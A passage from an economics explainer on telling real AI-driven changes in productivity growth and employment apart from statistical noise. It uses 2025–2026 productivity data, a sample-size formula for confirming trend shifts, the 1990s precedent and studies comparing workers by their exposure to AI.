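Growth over a full year is more reliable. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gave the first estimate for the year to the third quarter, and the revised figure is 2.4%. The third quarter's 4.9% came after three ordinary or weak quarters, with productivity growing at a rate of 2.1% in the second quarter and an implied average of only about 1.3% in the two before it.

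Whether 2.4% counts as an acceleration depends on the period it is compared with. It is 0.9 points above the average from 2007 to 2019, but only 0.2 points above the average since 1947.

Productivity growth also differed widely between parts of the economy in the same year. Output per hour fell 0.1% in manufacturing and rose 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations, so someone could argue for or against an AI boom by choosing which figure to cite.

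The share of business output that goes to workers fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could cause such a fall, but the share was declining long before generative AI, so the record low is only modest evidence of an effect from AI.

### How long a change in trend takes to confirm

A forecaster can estimate how many observations it takes to confirm a change in average growth:

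n = (2.8σ ÷ δ)²

Here δ is the change in the average and σ is the standard deviation of the individual observations. Averaging n independent observations reduces the noise to σ ÷ √n. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the measured change must be at least 1.96 times that noise. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the real change must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 times the noise, which makes it about 2.8 times the noise in total.

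σ is the sample standard deviation of the observations. The 13 monthly payroll changes that Money Tracker Daily lists from November 2025 to November 2026 average 62,000 and have a standard deviation of about 104,000. Sampling error accounts for about half of that variance. At that σ, confirming a slowdown of 100,000 jobs a month would take nine months, and a slowdown of 50,000 would take 34.

For quarterly productivity growth, σ is probably near three percentage points. Basu, Fernald and Kimball's technology series, which runs to 1996, has an annual standard deviation of 1.5 points. Averaging four independent quarters halves the noise, so the standard deviation for a single quarter would be about 3 points. This is only a rough guide, because the series measures technology rather than output per hour. The uncertainty matters because confirming a one-point rise takes 49 quarters if σ is 2.5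 points and 97 if it is 3.5.

The formula assumes that each observation is independent of the one before, which is often wrong. If fast quarters tend to follow fast quarters, as they might during a recovery, each new quarter adds less information. Measurement errors often have the opposite effect. If statisticians overestimate output in one quarter and get it right in the next, growth looks too fast and then too slow. When ρ is the correlation between one quarter's growth and the next, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, the forecaster multiplies n by:

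(1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

The table shows the number of quarters needed to confirm a rise in productivity growth when σ is 3 points.

| Rise in trend | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 283 | 424 | 189 |
| 1 point | 71 | 106 | 48 |
| 2 points | 18 | 27 | 12 |
| 3 points | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 points | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If quarterly growth rates are independent of one another, a one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth takes almost 18 years to confirm, and a three-point rise takes two. A few years of national productivity data are therefore enough to test the dramatic AI forecasts, but testing the modest ones will take until at least the end of the decade.

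In the payroll figures, ρ is about −0.55, because strong and weak months have tended to alternate. If that estimate is right, detecting a 50,000-job slowdown would take 10 months instead of 34. But 13 months of data are too few to estimate ρ well, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on the shorter wait.

The formula also assumes that the old trend is known exactly. If the forecaster has to estimate it from all 318 quarters since 1947, confirming a one-point rise takes about 91 quarters instead of 71. An estimate based only on recent quarters would be more relevant but less certain, so the wait would be longer still.

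A forecaster can still update before a shift is confirmed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that trend productivity growth has risen from 2.2% to 5.2%, and σ is 3 points. The first estimate for the third quarter, 3.6%, fits both trends about equally well, so the probability stays near 10%. The revised estimate, 4.9%, is about 1.5 times as likely under the higher trend, so the probability rises to 14%.

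Growth over the full year was only 2.4%, which would be surprising if the higher trend had begun a year earlier, so the probability that it did falls to about 2%. The third quarter is therefore slight evidence for a very recent boom, but the full year is strong evidence against one that began in 2025.

### Recognising the 1995 acceleration

Productivity growth rose by about 1.5 points after 1995. With σ at 3 points, the formula implies that confirming a rise of that size would take 32 quarters, or until the end of 2003. The boom ended in 2004, so productivity data alone would not have confirmed it until it was nearly over.

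Forecasters recognised it sooner than that, but still slowly. Most raised their long-run forecasts substantially only around the end of the decade. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams compared economists' forecasts with the data available at the time. They found that a simple learning rule described the forecasts very well:

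new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain is the weight a forecaster gives to new data. If it were 10% a year, the forecaster would take six to seven years to recognise half of a permanent change. A higher gain would shorten the delay but make the forecaster respond to more false alarms.

Revisions to the data further delayed recognition of the 1990s boom. In 1999, for instance, the government began counting business software as investment, which raised its estimates of past growth. Forecasters in 1997 didn't have the figures that now make the boom look obvious.

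James Kahn and Robert Rich found a faster method in *Tracking the New Economy* (2007). They combined data on productivity, consumer spending and workers' pay. Spending and pay should also grow faster when the productivity trend improves, because households spend more if they expect higher incomes, and pay tends to follow productivity over long periods. They calculated that the method would have detected the change within two years, whereas productivity data alone gave too little evidence.

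Kahn and Rich's method may work less well for AI, because pay might not follow productivity if AI replaces workers. Real hourly pay rose only 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while productivity rose 2.4%. Under their method, such weak pay growth would be evidence against a lasting acceleration, but weak pay growth could also mean that more of the gains are going to profits.

### Comparing workers by exposure to AI

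National figures can't separate AI's effect from everything else that affects the economy, so researchers compare workers whose tasks AI can do ("exposed" workers) with workers whose tasks it can't. If unemployment rises from 3% to 5% among exposed workers and from 5% to 6% among the others, it has risen by one percentage point more in the exposed group. That extra point is the estimate of AI's effect, provided nothing else hit the exposed group harder.

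*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study for Anthropic, measures how exposed occupations are to AI. It counts the tasks that a language model could do twice as fast and that people already use Claude for at work. Automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. Computer programmers score highest, at 75% of their tasks, and 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero.

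One study compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with workers whose exposure score was zero. Unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group since ChatGPT's release, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The study's method could detect a gap of roughly one percentage point.

A one-point rise among a quarter of workers would add about 0.25 points to national unemployment, close to the smallest change detectable in the national figures. So the comparison doesn't reveal effects much smaller than those visible in the national rate, but it does help identify the cause.

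Massenkoff and McCrory also describe larger shocks. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers" would double unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers from 3% to 6%. That would add about 0.75 points to the national rate, which could be mistaken for an ordinary slowdown, but the three-point rise in the exposed group should be easy to detect. If employers laid off all of the most exposed tenth of workers, unemployment would rise from 3% to 43% in the exposed quarter and from 4% to 13% nationally, which would be obvious without a statistical test.

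The method misses job losses that spread evenly. If laid-off programmers stopped eating out and restaurants then laid off cooks, unemployment would rise in both groups and the gap between them would understate the total job losses.

Before ChatGPT, the exposed workers also earned 47% more than the other group and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. A downturn that mainly hit highly paid office workers would therefore look like an effect of AI.

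Results also depend on how researchers measure exposure to AI. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, August 2025) tried five measures. On the main one, unemployment between 2022 and early 2025 rose 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were displacing workers. On two of the other measures, exposed workers did worse, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. All three gaps are below the one-point threshold that Massenkoff and McCrory give for their own comparison, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

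### Young workers and hiring

The clearest sign of an effect so far is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover far more people than the household survey. By its November 2025 estimate, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to employment in less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment had held steady. The estimate controls for shocks that affect a whole firm. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and it remained when the study excluded technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely.

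A decline like this could easily go unnoticed in national data. If the affected group were 3% of all workers, a 16% fall in its employment would eliminate less than 0.5% of all jobs, and some of the people affected would find other work or return to education.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar pattern in the household survey. The share of young workers starting a job in an unexposed occupation has been stable at about 2% a month, while the share starting one in a highly exposed occupation has fallen by about half a percentage point. They estimate a 14% average drop in hiring into exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, which is only just statistically significant. They found no such drop among workers over 25.

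Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) reach a similar conclusion about workers in general in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They combined occupations' exposure to AI with how often job advertisements in each industry ask for AI skills. Since late 2022, the rate at which unemployed people find jobs has fallen most among workers who score highly on both measures. Layoffs have not risen noticeably faster for these workers than for others.

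Ahn and Carollo used these flows to estimate the natural rate of unemployment, the level unemployment tends towards when the economy is in neither a boom nor a recession. For each group of workers, they removed the effect of the business cycle from the rates at which people lose and find jobs, then calculated where unemployment would settle. They estimate that the natural rate has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since language models became widespread, "albeit with considerable uncertainty". A second method, based on how unevenly job prospects are spread across workers, gave a rise of 0.10–0.15 points.

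A small fall in hiring can cause such a rise. In the flow equation, if 1.2% of workers become unemployed each month, lowering the job-finding rate from 27% to 25.7% raises unemployment by 0.2 percentage points. The estimate is also consistent with the recent fall in unemployment, because unemployment also depends on the business cycle and on how many people are looking for work.

These findings all point to weaker hiring, but they are not fully independent. Massenkoff and McCrory use the same household survey as Ahn and Carollo, so an unusual sample would affect both results. Ahn and Carollo also found signs of recovery in the first half of 2026, when the most affected workers began finding jobs more easily. The evidence for a lasting decline in demand for these workers would be stronger if hiring had kept weakening as AI improved.

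Changes in the mix of occupations give less evidence of a shift. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found that the mix has changed somewhat faster than in the past. But according to a Brookings review, the pace over the past three years resembles that of the years after computers and the internet became commercial products, and it did not accelerate after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab also found no relationship between exposure to AI and recent changes in employment or unemployment. These findings are evidence against large disruption so far, but a slowdown in hiring of people in their early twenties would barely change the overall mix.

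### Interest rates, investment and other explanations

Some of the weakness in occupations exposed to AI began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. The risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, then levelled off.

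Unemployment insurance records miss most new graduates, who often can't claim benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and this difference also appeared before ChatGPT was released.

Interest rates are one possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and higher rates discourage firms from hiring for projects that take years to pay off, including much software development. Frank and colleagues found a large apparent negative effect on exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release when they left interest rates out of their statistical model. The effect almost disappeared when they allowed rates to affect exposed occupations differently from other occupations.

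This is a strong objection to treating November 2022 as the start of AI's effects, but it doesn't prove that interest rates were the cause. The data run from 2015 to October 2025 and contain only one sharp rise in rates, which nearly coincided with the spread of generative AI. Interest rates also don't easily explain why young workers did so much worse than experienced ones in the same occupations, unless firms cut junior hiring first.

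Later data could help to separate the two explanations. Interest rates are now well below their 2023 peak, so if high rates caused the weakness, hiring in exposed occupations should have improved. The recovery that Ahn and Carollo found in early 2026 fits that explanation. They suggest another possible reason for it, which is that employers have become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December 2026, but a quarter-point rise would probably have too small an effect to settle the question.

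The Brookings review lists other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations, including how much firms overhired during the pandemic, how easily people can work remotely, and how much employers depend on immigrants or suffer from tariffs. It also warns against relying on companies' own explanations for layoffs. An executive may prefer blaming AI to admitting having hired too many people.

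Spending on AI also complicates the national figures, because building data centres adds to GDP and creates jobs before anyone uses the AI that will run in them. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, while total payrolls fell. New jobs in factories and construction could therefore offset office job losses in the national unemployment rate. If the spending stopped, unemployment could rise because builders lost work, even if AI had replaced nobody.

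The same spending can raise labour productivity simply by giving workers more equipment, so a forecaster looking for gains from using AI should check whether TFP is also growing faster. The gains should also appear in industries that use AI heavily, such as finance and professional services, as well as those that build chips and data centres.
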